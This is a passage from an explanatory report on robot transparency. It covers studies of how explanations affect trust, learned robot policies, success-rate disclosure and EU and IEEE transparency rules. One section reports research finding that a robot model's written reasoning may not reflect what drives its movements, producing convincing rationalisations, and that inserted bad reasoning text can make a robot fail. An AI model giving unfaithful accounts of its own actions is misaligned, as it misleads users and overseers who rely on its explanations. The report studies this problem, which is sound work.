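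The explanation didn't seem to make the task more demanding. Participants who heard it reported no greater workload and counted the barrels just as accurately. The robot gave only four short messages per mission, so this doesn't show that people could cope with constant commentary. Kox and colleagues note that some other studies have found that transparency increases workload, while others have found that it reduces workload or has no effect.

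Only the transparent robot spoke, so its voice may have raised trust regardless of what it said. Kox and colleagues reply that its updates made no difference to trust during training, when everything went to plan. This makes the voice alone an unlikely explanation, but a robot that said something uninformative at the turn would have been a better comparison than a silent one.

### Calibration or persuasion?

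There is a good case that the explanation improved calibration, though this depends on what people should have thought when the robot turned. An unexplained turn could mean that the robot has a fault. A coherent reason makes a fault less likely, if a faulty robot would often be unable to give one. The turn alone didn't justify a loss of trust, and people who heard the reason avoided one. Those who saw the mission fail then trusted the robot less, as they should have.

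But the robot gave the same explanation before success and before failure. In the failed mission the explanation was misleading, because the riverbed hadn't dried out fully. Participants couldn't see the river when the robot turned, so they had no way to check. At that point, the explanation supported trust in the robot equally whether it was right or wrong, which is closer to persuading people than to helping them trust it by the right amount.

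In an invented example, a robot makes 100 suggestions, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Without an explanation, people follow 60% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90%. An informative explanation leads people to follow 90% of the right suggestions but only 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Correct decisions |
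|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42 | 18 | 54 |
| Persuasive explanation | 63 | 27 | 66 |
| Informative explanation | 63 | 9 | 84 |

With the persuasive explanation, people make more correct decisions because the robot is usually right, but they also follow 50% more wrong suggestions. If following a wrong suggestion does five times as much harm as refusing a right one, the total harm rises from 118 units to 142 with the persuasive explanation and falls to 52 with the informative one.

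A trust questionnaire would probably show an improvement in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers have to include occasions when the robot is wrong and let people refuse. Kox and colleagues included a failure, but their participants had to stay close to the robot throughout, so the experiment couldn't measure reliance.

The robot could also have told people that it hadn't checked whether the riverbed was firm, which would have given them a reason to be cautious. This would probably have reduced their trust before the crossing, and a researcher looking for higher trust would have counted that as a failure.

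### Decisions and average effects

*Transparency in HRI* (Nesset, Robb and colleagues, 2021) used a hospital triage scenario in which a robot assesses a patient with suspected Covid-19 on arrival. The effect of the robot's errors on trust depended on how transparent the interaction was. People also made better-informed decisions about their health when the interaction was highly transparent.

That result is more useful than a higher trust score, because a patient who doubts the robot can still learn from it why a symptom matters, and then ask a nurse. But a study of calibration would need to measure separately whether people make better-informed decisions and whether they notice when the robot is wrong.

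Extra information can also improve people's opinion of a robot without affecting their trust. In *Here's Looking at You, Robot* (2023), people debated with a robot whether to push someone off a footbridge to save others. Additional information on a screen made the robot seem more competent but was not correlated with trust in it. People paid attention mainly to the robot's gaze and speech.

The best available estimate of the average effect comes from research on AI in general. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Squaring this gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by their own scale.

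The results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. Based on the published spread, the true correlation probably ranges from almost zero in some settings to nearly 0.4 in others. Most of the systems were not robots, and findings about a medical program that explains a diagnosis on a screen may not apply well to a robot moving around someone's kitchen.

Transparency could be weakly correlated with trust even if explanations help people distinguish good systems from bad ones. Such explanations would raise trust in the good systems and lower it in the bad ones, so the average correlation could be close to zero. Atf and Lewis cite a similar point by Rudin and colleagues, that an interpretable model only lets users judge whether to trust it, and may create distrust. The average can't show whether explanations helped people in this way, because it doesn't compare trust with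 how reliable each system was.

People may also rely on other clues. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna by Cech and Wagner in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference, and people trusted the tool mainly because researchers, rather than a company, had made it. Relying on who made a tool is a reasonable shortcut, but it is little help in judging whether a particular answer is right. A label reading "Emergency Guide Robot" may have had a similar effect on people in a university building.

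### Does a transparent robot need less trust?

Another view is that transparency should replace some trust. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) credit Bryson and Rauwolf with the argument that people need trust only when a robot is not fully transparent. If Ana can see that the robot has a firm grip on her cup and is about to set it down in the middle of the table, she doesn't have to take its competence on trust, though she still needs trust for whatever she can't check.

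This is why higher trust is a strange goal for transparency. It suggests testing instead whether people check the right things and step in when they should. Too little transparency can make even a working robot hard to use. Wortham and Theodorou describe a study by Kim and Hinds at an American hospital, where nurses kept wondering whether the robots were supposed to act as they did, and sometimes mistook correct behaviour for errors.

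But transparency can't completely remove the need for trust. Kox and colleagues point out that delegating a task saves no time if a person has to keep track of everything the robot does. Ana would do better to make the tea herself than to watch a display for the whole delivery. She also has to trust the display, which may have errors or rely on a dirty sensor. Even a perfect view of the robot's decisions wouldn't show her how often they turn out well, so she would also need a record of its past performance.

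Transparency may therefore be most useful if it tells people when to pay attention. A robot that usually grips cups well but has trouble with wet ones could ask Ana to watch when it picks up a wet cup. She could then ignore it the rest of the time without trusting it blindly. This would work only if the robot could recognise when it was likely to fail. People might also rely too much on the warnings and assume that all is well whenever the robot is silent.

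### Companions that work through illusion

Companion robots are supposed to make people feel less alone, and they may be less useful if people understand them too well. In the objection Wortham and Theodorou describe, people value companions partly because they think a companion has purposes of its own and has chosen to spend time with them. A machine openly built to keep people company has no such purposes, so understanding it might spoil the companionship.

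Wortham and Theodorou call this a hypothesis and mention a possible counterexample. People know that a television has no feelings, but they can still find it company to have one on. Perhaps people can enjoy the illusion without believing it, as they do with a play.

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) partly tests this question with 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An adult interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she explained what the robot lacked, such as intelligence, feelings and a sense of self. For example, she said that someone had put the story into its computer beforehand. She told the other children unrelated facts, such as what kinds of creature appear in fairy tales. The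 two scripts were nearly identical in length, and the robot said the same things to every child.

The children then rated the robot from 1 to 5.

| | Unrelated facts | Told what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seems alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Has humanlike mental capacities | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Feels like being with someone | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |

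All the differences were statistically significant except the one for closeness. Children who had just heard that the robot had no mind found it much less humanlike, but felt almost as close to it. The published figures are still compatible with a small loss of closeness, up to about 0.4 points.

Whether the fall in trust is good depends on what the children meant by trust. Van Straten and colleagues define it as a belief that someone is honest and means well. A robot that can only repeat what is in its computer can't mean well in the ordinary sense, so lower trust was arguably more accurate. But the robot was no less reliable at games, and the study didn't test whether the children would follow its instructions. The scores also varied much more among the children who learned what the robot lacked, so the information seems to have affected some far more than others.

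What people disclose about a robot matters too. In three earlier studies, showing children that a robot was a programmed machine, or introducing it as one, had little effect on how they saw it. Children can accept that people built a robot and still think it has a mind. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that their own explanations worked because these directly addressed the robot's mind. If so, telling the owner of a companion doll that it is a machine may do little to correct their belief that it misses them.

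Some children may have just repeated what an adult had told them moments earlier. One of the two scales for humanlike qualities used statements close to the adult's own words, but scores also fell sharply on the other scale, so repetition is less of a concern. The study's transparency was also limited, because an assistant secretly controlled the robot in both groups. The researchers explained in class afterwards that the robot didn't work by itself.

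The experiment counts against the strongest version of the objection, since the children didn't need to think the robot was humanlike to feel close to it. It is weaker evidence about therapy or long-term companionship. The children played games with Nao once, for a few minutes, and the researchers measured how they felt about the robot, not whether they benefited from it. An older person who lives alone with a talking doll for a year may depend much more on the illusion that it is humanlike.

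Designers can still separate the beliefs that make a companion pleasant from those that affect someone's safety. If a doll's owner half-believes that it waited for them all day, correcting this might take away some comfort. But an owner who wrongly believes it will call for help if they fall needs to know beforehand that it can't.

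## Can robots run by learned models be made as transparent?

Designers can make only part of a robot run by learned models as transparent as a robot with a hand-written plan. The robot can display the steps it is working through, much as R5 displays its drives, but the network that turns each step into movement has no named parts to display. The robot can also give its reasons in words, and people can learn how often it succeeds, but neither reliably explains why it moved as it did.

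### From a camera image to a movement

A common general-purpose type of learned policy is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. If one controlled the tea robot, it would work roughly like this:

1. Software converts the latest camera image and the instruction "bring Ana the cup" into lists of numbers.
2. The network combines these numbers with stored values called weights, and passes the results through many layers.
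3. The last layer produces a few numbers that specify a movement, such as how far to shift the hand in each direction and whether to close the gripper.
4. The robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

The weights come from demonstrations. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the usual training data as recordings that pair the robot's sensor readings at each moment with the action that followed. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is close to the demonstrated action.

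This is a lot like reactive planning, because the network computes the next movement, or a short burst of movements, from the current situation. But it has no drives or releasers. If the robot slows down near Ana's foot, it may be because the people who demonstrated the task slowed down near feet, or because they slowed down near table legs and a foot looks similar. Either way, the tendency is spread over a huge number of unlabelled weights.

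An engineer could log every number inside a network, much as R5 logs its plan, but Ana could not make sense of the log without named elements. Listing every possible case is also infeasible. R5's six drives gave 224 cases, but a colour image just 200 pixels wide and 200 high contains 120,000 numbers, each of which can vary.

### A planner on top of the policy

Google DeepMind splits control of a robot between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the upper model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, as the robot's high-level brain. It takes instructions from people, observes the room, works out the steps and tracks progress until the task is done. The lower model, Gemini Robotics 2, is a VLA that turns images and language into motor commands. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu), the upper model can pass movements to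 any VLA and use tools such as Google Search.

The layered robots of the 1990s also had a slow planner above a fast reactive system. Both layers are now neural networks, so no programmer wrote the rules for either. But the upper layer can give its plan in words that people can read. It also has to keep track of which step it is on. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google showed the upper model tracking its own progress on a live video feed. A display for bystanders would need that progress information.

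In July 2026 a humanoid running the two models could walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. It could also tie knots, seal a ziplock bag, and work for several minutes on tasks involving hundreds of decisions. Parada acknowledged that the robots still needed to move faster.

A newer VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, it controlled a humanoid's hands and arms while the upper model tracked the workflow, and the robot succeeded in 96% of pick-and-pack operations, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

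It is less clear how close this is to a useful home robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity". Yet that same month Rachman and colleagues, one of whom Parada's announcement lists as a member of the Gemini Robotics team, wrote that mechanical hands fall far short of human ones. They also quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* notes that most industrial robots in use still follow scripts or have a remote operator. Explaining a learned policy to strangers is therefore mostly a future problem.

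### Showing people the steps

The most obvious substitute for a plan trace is a list of the upper layer's steps. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a list with 35 people and a pair of robot arms. In this system, a person types a request such as "clean up the table" and a language model turns it into a list of actions like "pick and place" or "pour". Each action expands into smaller ones, such as moving the hand to a position or closing the gripper. A simulated robot can carry out the whole list before the real one does.

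Each person did one task, either setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing up, with three versions of the system. One version hid the plan, another showed only the main actions, and the full version let people open up each action, step through the plan and edit it.

People rated the full version more transparent than the one with no plan (4.77 against 4.34 out of 7, p = 0.026) and felt more in control of it. The version that showed only the main actions did not differ significantly from either of the others on these measures. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to interact with a plan as well as see it.

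That goes a little beyond the evidence. The full version added both editing and extra detail, so either could have produced the improvement. Seeing the main actions may also have helped by an amount too small to detect with 35 people. The result is also fragile. Three versions make three pairs to compare, and a common correction for this lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. The p-value of 0.026 would not meet that threshold.

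The ratings came from six statements in the TOROS scale, so they measure how transparent the system seemed, not how well people understood it. People might have learned something from a list of actions without noticing, as they seem to have done from R5's display in the Bath video study. The baseline was also fairly informative, because people who saw no plan could still watch the simulation.

In their comments, nineteen people said that seeing the actions helped them understand the plan, and one said it showed where the system had interpreted a request differently from what they meant. R5's display could not show such misunderstandings, because nobody gave R5 requests.

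People found the full version, which included editing, more demanding than the one that showed only the main actions, and it did not significantly improve their success at the task. The difference in effort was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three tasks, where one person said the additional features "seemed unnecessary". On average, people revised their plans about seven times with the full version and fewer than four times with the others.

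Six people complained that similar requests produced different plans. One still didn't understand at the end why a request had worked in the first trial and failed in the next two. Language models generate text partly at random, and a different order of actions sometimes left an arm where it couldn't reach its target. So a person who has read the robot's plan for a request can't assume that the same request will produce the same plan next time. Saving a plan that worked would help, and the system let people go back to earlier versions.

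These results are also difficult to apply to a robot with a VLA. In this study, conventional control software carried out each action, so the plan on the screen was also the program that moved the arms. In a two-level robot, "pick up the cup" is only an instruction to another network. If that network moves the arm towards the sugar bowl instead, the display will still show "pick up the cup".

### Asking the robot for its reasons

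The robot could also explain itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* advertises a robot that can explain its approach while it acts and that people can redirect in everyday language. This would suit Ben in the doorway, who has no screen to look at. But a fluent explanation isn't evidence that the reasons it gives caused the movement.

In the two-level design, the upper model doesn't control the arm directly. If Ana asks it why the arm jerked, the model may have to infer the answer from what it can observe, much as she would.

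Some VLAs avoid this split by writing out their reasoning before they move and using that text when they choose the movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call such text functional if writing it makes the robot perform better and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the movement, so text can be functional without being faithful.

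The structure of the model shows how this can happen:

P(text, movement | image) = P(text | image) × P(movement | text, image)

The image appears in the last term alongside the text, so the network can choose its movement straight from the image and ignore what it has just written. Training doesn't rule this out. *Do What You Say* gives the quantity that training tries to reduce as a weighted sum:

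total error = weight₁ × error in the text + weight₂ × error in the movement

A network can reduce both errors by learning to write good explanations and to make good movements, without the second depending on the first.

Suppose the tea robot writes "the cup is full, so I will move slowly" and then moves slowly. It might have moved just as slowly with an empty cup, because everyone in the demonstrations carried cups slowly. One test is to change "full" to "empty" in the text, without changing the camera image, and see whether the robot speeds up. If it doesn't, the sentence had no influence on its speed. Another test is to empty the cup and see whether both the text and the speed change.

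Foutter and colleagues looked for the problem in a model that drives cars. On 200 driving scenes, they compared the model before and after extra training that rewarded accurate driving. A human annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The extra training often improved the car's path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. If the reasoning had been guiding the car, better driving should usually have come with better reasoning. This evidence is indirect, though, because they didn't alter the reasoning text to see what the car would do.

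*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests whether the reasoning text a simulated robot writes influences its movement. The researchers swapped the names of things in the robot's instruction, which made it fail more often. They then left the bad instruction in place but replaced the robot's reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. The text therefore did influence the movement, so someone could correct the robot by correcting its text, or make it fail by inserting bad text.

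Across 40 simulated tasks, corrupting the robot's reasoning did the most damage when the robot could work out what to do only from the words. This suggests that the robot relies less on its own text when the scene makes the goal obvious. In Ana's kitchen, with one cup on the counter and one person at the table, the robot might bring the tea regardless of what it had written.

Even text that influences a movement may leave out other causes of it. The simulated robot's text helped determine which goal the robot pursued, but it may not have explained the speed or path of the arm.

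Researchers are trying to make robots' stated reasons more reliable. *Do What You Say* describes a way to check, while the robot is running, whether its actions match its written plan. Foutter and colleagues instead trained a second network, Pinocchio, to detect contradictions between the scene, a driving model's reasoning steps and its movement, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. By their measure, this improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method of aligning reasoning with action, and by 18% over training on driving accuracy alone. The model also responded better to rare situations they had added to images.

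But they acknowledge that a model can pass every consistency check and still select its movements through a process other than the one it describes. Its explanation would then be a convincing rationalisation, which may be worse for a bystander than an obviously bad one. People were already too confident when R5 spoke, even though its remarks came from the plan that controlled it.

### Telling people how often the robot succeeds

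People who can't see why a robot moves as it does can at least know how well it usually performs. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people interpret this information, using answers from 101 of the 112 people recruited online.

Each person considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. Before watching a video of the attempt, they saw some combination of four kinds of information, or none.

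| Information | Example | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a similar task | It succeeded in 4 out of 5 attempts | 84% |
| Estimated success rate on this task | It expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
| Past failure on a similar task | It grasped the can and then stopped | 71% |
| Likely failure on this task | It may pick up the wrong object | 63% |

People interpreted success rates broadly as engineers intend, and the higher the rate, the more comfortable they were with the idea of the robot doing the task in their home. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable, but did make them feel better informed. This is good for trust calibration, since someone who knows how a robot might drop a vase has a reason to stand closer to it.

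Their predictions were less impressive. The researchers counted people who agreed that they were confident in the robot as predicting success, and everyone else as predicting failure. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved these predictions, and people who had it were right 61.9% of the time. The robots' average success rate was about 66%, so someone who expected success every time would have been right slightly more often. This is partly because the scoring treated "neutral" answers as predictions of failure, which they weren't.

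When people expressed the highest confidence, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%. Whether they were overconfident depends on what they meant, since a robot that drops one cup in four may be good enough for plastic cups but useless for hot tea. Similarly, the 96% in the Mercedes-Benz trial would be too low if Ana had a baby on her lap and needed 99%. That rate is also for packing parts in a factory, so we can infer little from it about how reliably a robot would handle tea.

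Comments were split almost evenly between those preferring real data (31) and those preferring the robot's estimates (30). Nineteen people said that real data helped only if the earlier task was similar enough. The researchers had taken the estimates from real test results and presented them as the robot's own, which made them more reliable than they might be in practice. A robot attempting something new would have to produce its own estimate, which could be wrong.

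Real data can also mislead when there is little of it. A robot that succeeds in four out of five attempts seems 80% reliable, but a robot whose true success rate is 40% has about a 9% chance of succeeding at least four times in five. Reporting the number of attempts along with the percentage would help people who know how to interpret it.

When asked what else they wanted, 38 people said more of the same, such as further examples of failure. Others wanted to know the robot's strength, what it could sense, how fast it worked, how bad a failure could be and whether it could recover from one. Some wanted to know how it coped with unfamiliar rooms or unexpected obstacles.

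The researchers then questioned 14 people who were watching a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. The arm regularly missed, dropped a can or pushed one into the shelf. These people had similar preferences but more concrete worries. One imagined a can landing on their ceramic tile floor, and another asked whether a failure would damage "anything or anyone". With only 14 people, the study can't show that seeing a robot in person changes what people want to know. But it suggests that success rates should come with a description of the damage a failure could do.

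None of this replaces a live display. A success rate might help Ana decide whether to ask for tea, but she can't tell from it whether the arm is about to move.

### Behaviour trees written by a language model

A hybrid design recovers some of the transparency that a learned policy loses. In *LLM-HBT* and *From Dialogue to Execution*, a language model writes a behaviour tree, and ordinary software then runs it reactively. In the tea robot, a learned policy could carry out the "grasp cup" action, and an image model could evaluate the "holding cup?" condition.

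| Part of the robot | What people can inspect | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tree | The finished tree | Why the language model wrote this one |
| Running the tree | Which branch is active and which condition failed | Very little, if the log is accurate |
| Checking "holding cup?" | The answer | How the image model reached it |
| Carrying out "grasp cup" | The action's name and whether it has finished | Why the hand moves as it does |

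The tree gives the robot a plan trace again, so it can support the same displays, explanations and formal checks as a hand-written tree. The display shows the branch that is controlling the robot, whereas nobody can guarantee that a VLA's written reasoning reflects what controls its actions.

The guarantees do not cover the learned models at the ends of the tree's branches. A check may show that the tree calls "put cup down" only at the table, but not that the learned policy puts the cup down gently, or at all. Conditions evaluated by a learned model are also less dependable than simple sensor tests. If an image model gets "holding cup?" wrong 1% of the time and the tree checks it ten times a second, there will be an error about once every ten seconds, assuming the errors are independent. The robot might then keep abandoning its delivery to grasp a cup already in its hand. Checking only after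 each action, as *From Dialogue to Execution* does, avoids most of these errors, but the robot may not notice if it drops the cup later.

The robots in *LLM-HBT* add branches to their trees during a task when something fails, which is when a bystander most needs to know what will happen next. Checks that engineers made beforehand don't cover these new branches. A cautious designer could let the robot add only branches that engineers had already approved, or make it stop and ask a person first. Parada describes a benchmark that tests whether the upper Gemini model asks for human help when it is uncertain.

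### Which findings carry over from hand-written plans?

Findings about how people react to what they see and hear should mostly carry over to robots run by learned models, because people respond to a robot's behaviour whatever software produced it. Ben should still be able to tell from an early swing towards the right-hand cup which cup the robot is reaching for. A learned policy may not make that swing, however. It may copy clear gestures from the people who demonstrated the task, but it may also copy their hesitations and detours.

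Naming the robot's current goal probably helps with learned models too, since in the shared-control study software inferred the goal rather than taking it from a hand-written list of drives. The step that an upper model has given to a VLA is similar information, but the display needs to distinguish "the robot has been told to pick up the cup" from "the robot is picking up the cup", since only the instruction is certain.

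The accuracy of R5's display does not extend to the movements themselves. Formal checks of a plan still apply only if the plan is a tree or list that stays fixed while the robot runs.

It is still unclear whether a list of steps helps a stranger predict a two-level robot. Users of Schroder and colleagues' system had up to ten minutes to plan a task they had requested themselves, and Sheidlower and colleagues asked about the robot's success, not its next movement. The prediction test suggested for R5 would suit this robot too. Bystanders would see the robot with no display, with its current step displayed, or with its stated reasons displayed. In some trials, the learned policy should depart from the displayed step, to test whether people notice the mismatch and step back or keep trusting the display when they would be safer watching the arm.

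## What do standards and laws require robot makers to reveal?

In the European Union, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. From January 2027, some robots will also have to tell their operators what they are about to do and why. Voluntary standards cover more, including records for accident investigators, but none of these laws or standards includes a test of whether the people around a robot understand it.

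### The fourth principle of robotics

In September 2010, people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted five Principles of Robotics at a British research councils' retreat. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published them online in 2011. Under the fourth principle, robots should not be designed to exploit vulnerable users through deception; "instead their machine nature should be transparent".

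The principles have no legal force, so a company that ignores the fourth one faces no inspection or fine. The commentary in *Principles of Robotics* describes what one of the rules would do "if adopted", which implies that it wasn't yet binding.

The EPSRC principles have had some influence. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, sees the same five principles, slightly reordered, in the OECD's principles for AI, which the G20 countries also accepted. Bryson helped write the EPSRC principles, and the comparison seems to overstate how similar the two sets are on transparency. The OECD's transparency principle is about understanding and challenging a system's decisions, while the EPSRC's requires only that people can tell a robot is a machine. R5's visible wires would meet that requirement even if nobody knew what R5 was doing.

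The fifth principle, that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, may be more useful to an injured pedestrian.

### IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, so the final wording may differ in places. Wortham and Theodorou, who worked on the R5 experiments, co-wrote the paper.

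The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that person can understand. The draft covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system gets a separate grade for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

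Winfield and colleagues summarise the levels for two of the groups as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log records sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
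| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if...?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools to visualise the log |

An assessor grades a robot by checking whether it demonstrably has the feature required for each level. The test is simple, but it doesn't measure how well the feature works. A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so "complies with IEEE 7001" on a brochure could mean only that the robot comes with a manual. Winfield and colleagues call such a statement misleading and want makers to give the grade for every group.

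The standard leaves makers to decide how high a grade a robot needs. They are supposed to do this with an ethical risk assessment, using a method from the British standard BS 8611.

### Grading a care-home robot

Suppose a care home buys the tea robot. It comes with a printed manual. Residents can press a button to ask why the robot did something, and it answers with a sentence generated from its plan, but it can't answer "what if" questions. A camera keeps the last ten minutes of video. A log in the maker's own format records sensor readings, commands, motor outputs, the active drive and the condition that activated it.

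For users, the robot reaches levels 1 and 3. Levels for users aren't cumulative, so it doesn't matter that the manual isn't interactive.

Each level for accident investigators includes the requirements of the levels below it. The robot passes levels 1 and 2 but fails level 3 because its log doesn't follow a recognised standard. Its record of reasons, a level 4 feature, therefore doesn't count towards its grade, and it gets the same grade as a robot that records no decisions. The maker could reach level 4 just by changing the file format if a suitable standard existed, but in 2021 there was none for robots in general.

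The grade for users may be too high. A resident with dementia may forget that the button exists, or not understand the answer. In 2021 most robots couldn't answer the questions that levels 3 and 4 require. A language model can now answer both kinds fluently, but it may not give the real cause. An invented reason isn't honest, so it shouldn't count, but an assessor who only checks that the robot answers would miss it. Comparing a sample of answers with the log would be a better check.

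### What a plan trace adds to a sensor log

Winfield and colleagues think autonomous systems need an event recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Some roboticists call a robot's event recorder an "ethical black box".

Suppose the care-home robot spills tea on a resident. The log might look like this (all the values are invented):

| Time (seconds) | Sensors and motors | Decision | Reason |
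|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Person at 0.48 m, arm still | Avoid People in control | Person closer than 0.5 m |
| 0.5 | Person at 0.51 m, arm extends | Deliver Tea takes over | Nobody closer than 0.5 m |
| 1.0 | Person at 0.47 m, arm stops sharply and cup tips | Avoid People takes over | Person closer than 0.5 m |

An investigator with only the sensor and motor data would see an arm start and stop beside someone who had hardly moved, and might suspect a faulty motor. The last two columns, which come from the plan trace, show that the robot was switching between drives around a threshold, so the remedy is latching rather than a new motor.

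An investigator with the robot's software could sometimes reconstruct its decisions by running the recorded sensor readings back through the plan. But they would also need any internal state missing from those readings, such as the current priority of R5's Sleep drive. A plan trace makes this reconstruction unnecessary and doesn't require the maker to hand over its software.

The reasons for a robot's actions are harder to record when a learned policy controls it. The log can include the step the robot was working on and the network's output, but any reasoning the model wrote may not be what caused the movement.

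Recording also conflicts with privacy. Winfield and colleagues imagine a hospital vacuum cleaner that reaches level 3 for investigators without recording personal data. But even level 1 requires recording the robot's surroundings, which in a hospital include patients. Recording distance readings instead of video might be a compromise, though an investigator would learn less from them.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

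The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is legally binding and will apply from 20 January 2027. According to IBF Solutions, a correction moved the date from 14 January.

In its section on ergonomics, the regulation sets a requirement for machinery that has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy. Where relevant, makers must adapt such machinery to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including, for example, "what it is going to do and why". This is close to what Ana needs to know in her kitchen, but the duty applies only to machinery of this kind.

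It covers only operators, meaning people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. Ana probably counts as one when she orders tea, but Ben in the doorway and a pedestrian don't. If they are within the robot's danger zone, they are "exposed persons", whom the regulation protects in other ways. For instance, the machine must give a light or sound warning before it starts if the operator can't check that the danger zone is clear and the machine can't prevent itself from starting while someone is there. The warning must come early enough for anyone in the zone to get away or prevent the start.

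The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the product-testing company Intertek, suggests that the term may include models trained before sale if they adapt their behaviour in operation. If so, the duty to explain planned actions could apply to a robot with a learned policy but probably not to R5, whose hand-written plan is much easier to explain. Where current technology can't meet a requirement, makers need only come as close to it as possible.

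Self-evolving machinery must also be able to record the decisions of its safety software, and its maker must ensure that the data is kept for a year. The records are only for national authorities to check that the machine meets the regulation, and this provision gives an injured person no right to see them.

Most of the regulation concerns safe conduct. Makers must first remove hazards where they can, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about any that are left. They must also allow for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A maker who knows that people walk behind delivery robots therefore can't rely on a line in the manual telling them not to.

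The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover. A robot vacuum cleaner for the home is presumably excluded, while a model for hospitals isn't. It is less clear whether a care robot in someone's living room counts as a household appliance. A maker may also show a robot that doesn't comply at a trade fair, provided a visible sign says so and adequate measures protect people during demonstrations.

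### The 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" AI, which can include the software that stops a machine from hitting someone. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, and most of these rules no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from January 2027.

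*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, see two years of uncertainty. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record to show the driver or a safety representative why.

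The high-risk rules for AI in other products are also delayed until August 2028. If the forklift's software counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation will require a record of its safety decisions from January 2027. But Ståhl and Romani are right to worry about who can learn from an accident, since that record is for the authorities, not the driver.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

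Article 50 of the AI Act turns part of the fourth principle into law. Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The Digital Omnibus left that date unchanged, but gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text.

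The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* on 20 July 2026. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the guidelines give humanoid robots and companion devices as examples of systems that must disclose that they are AI. People must receive this information clearly, in an accessible form, and no later than their first interaction. Pinsent Masons explains that disclosure isn't required when it is already obvious that they are dealing with AI.

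A talking doll like Hyodol would therefore have to reveal that it is an AI, but not that a person wrote the line about waiting all day. The disclosure also might not change what its owner believes. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional robot teddy bear that announces it is a robot whenever it wakes up, yet the hazards they list still include the possibility that a child may come to think the bear cares for them. The studies of children described earlier support their caution, because introducing a robot as a machine had little effect on how children saw it.

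It is also doubtful whether a delivery robot "interacts directly" with a pedestrian who steps out of its way. If it does, the pedestrian learns that the robot uses AI, but this doesn't help them predict which side it will pass on.

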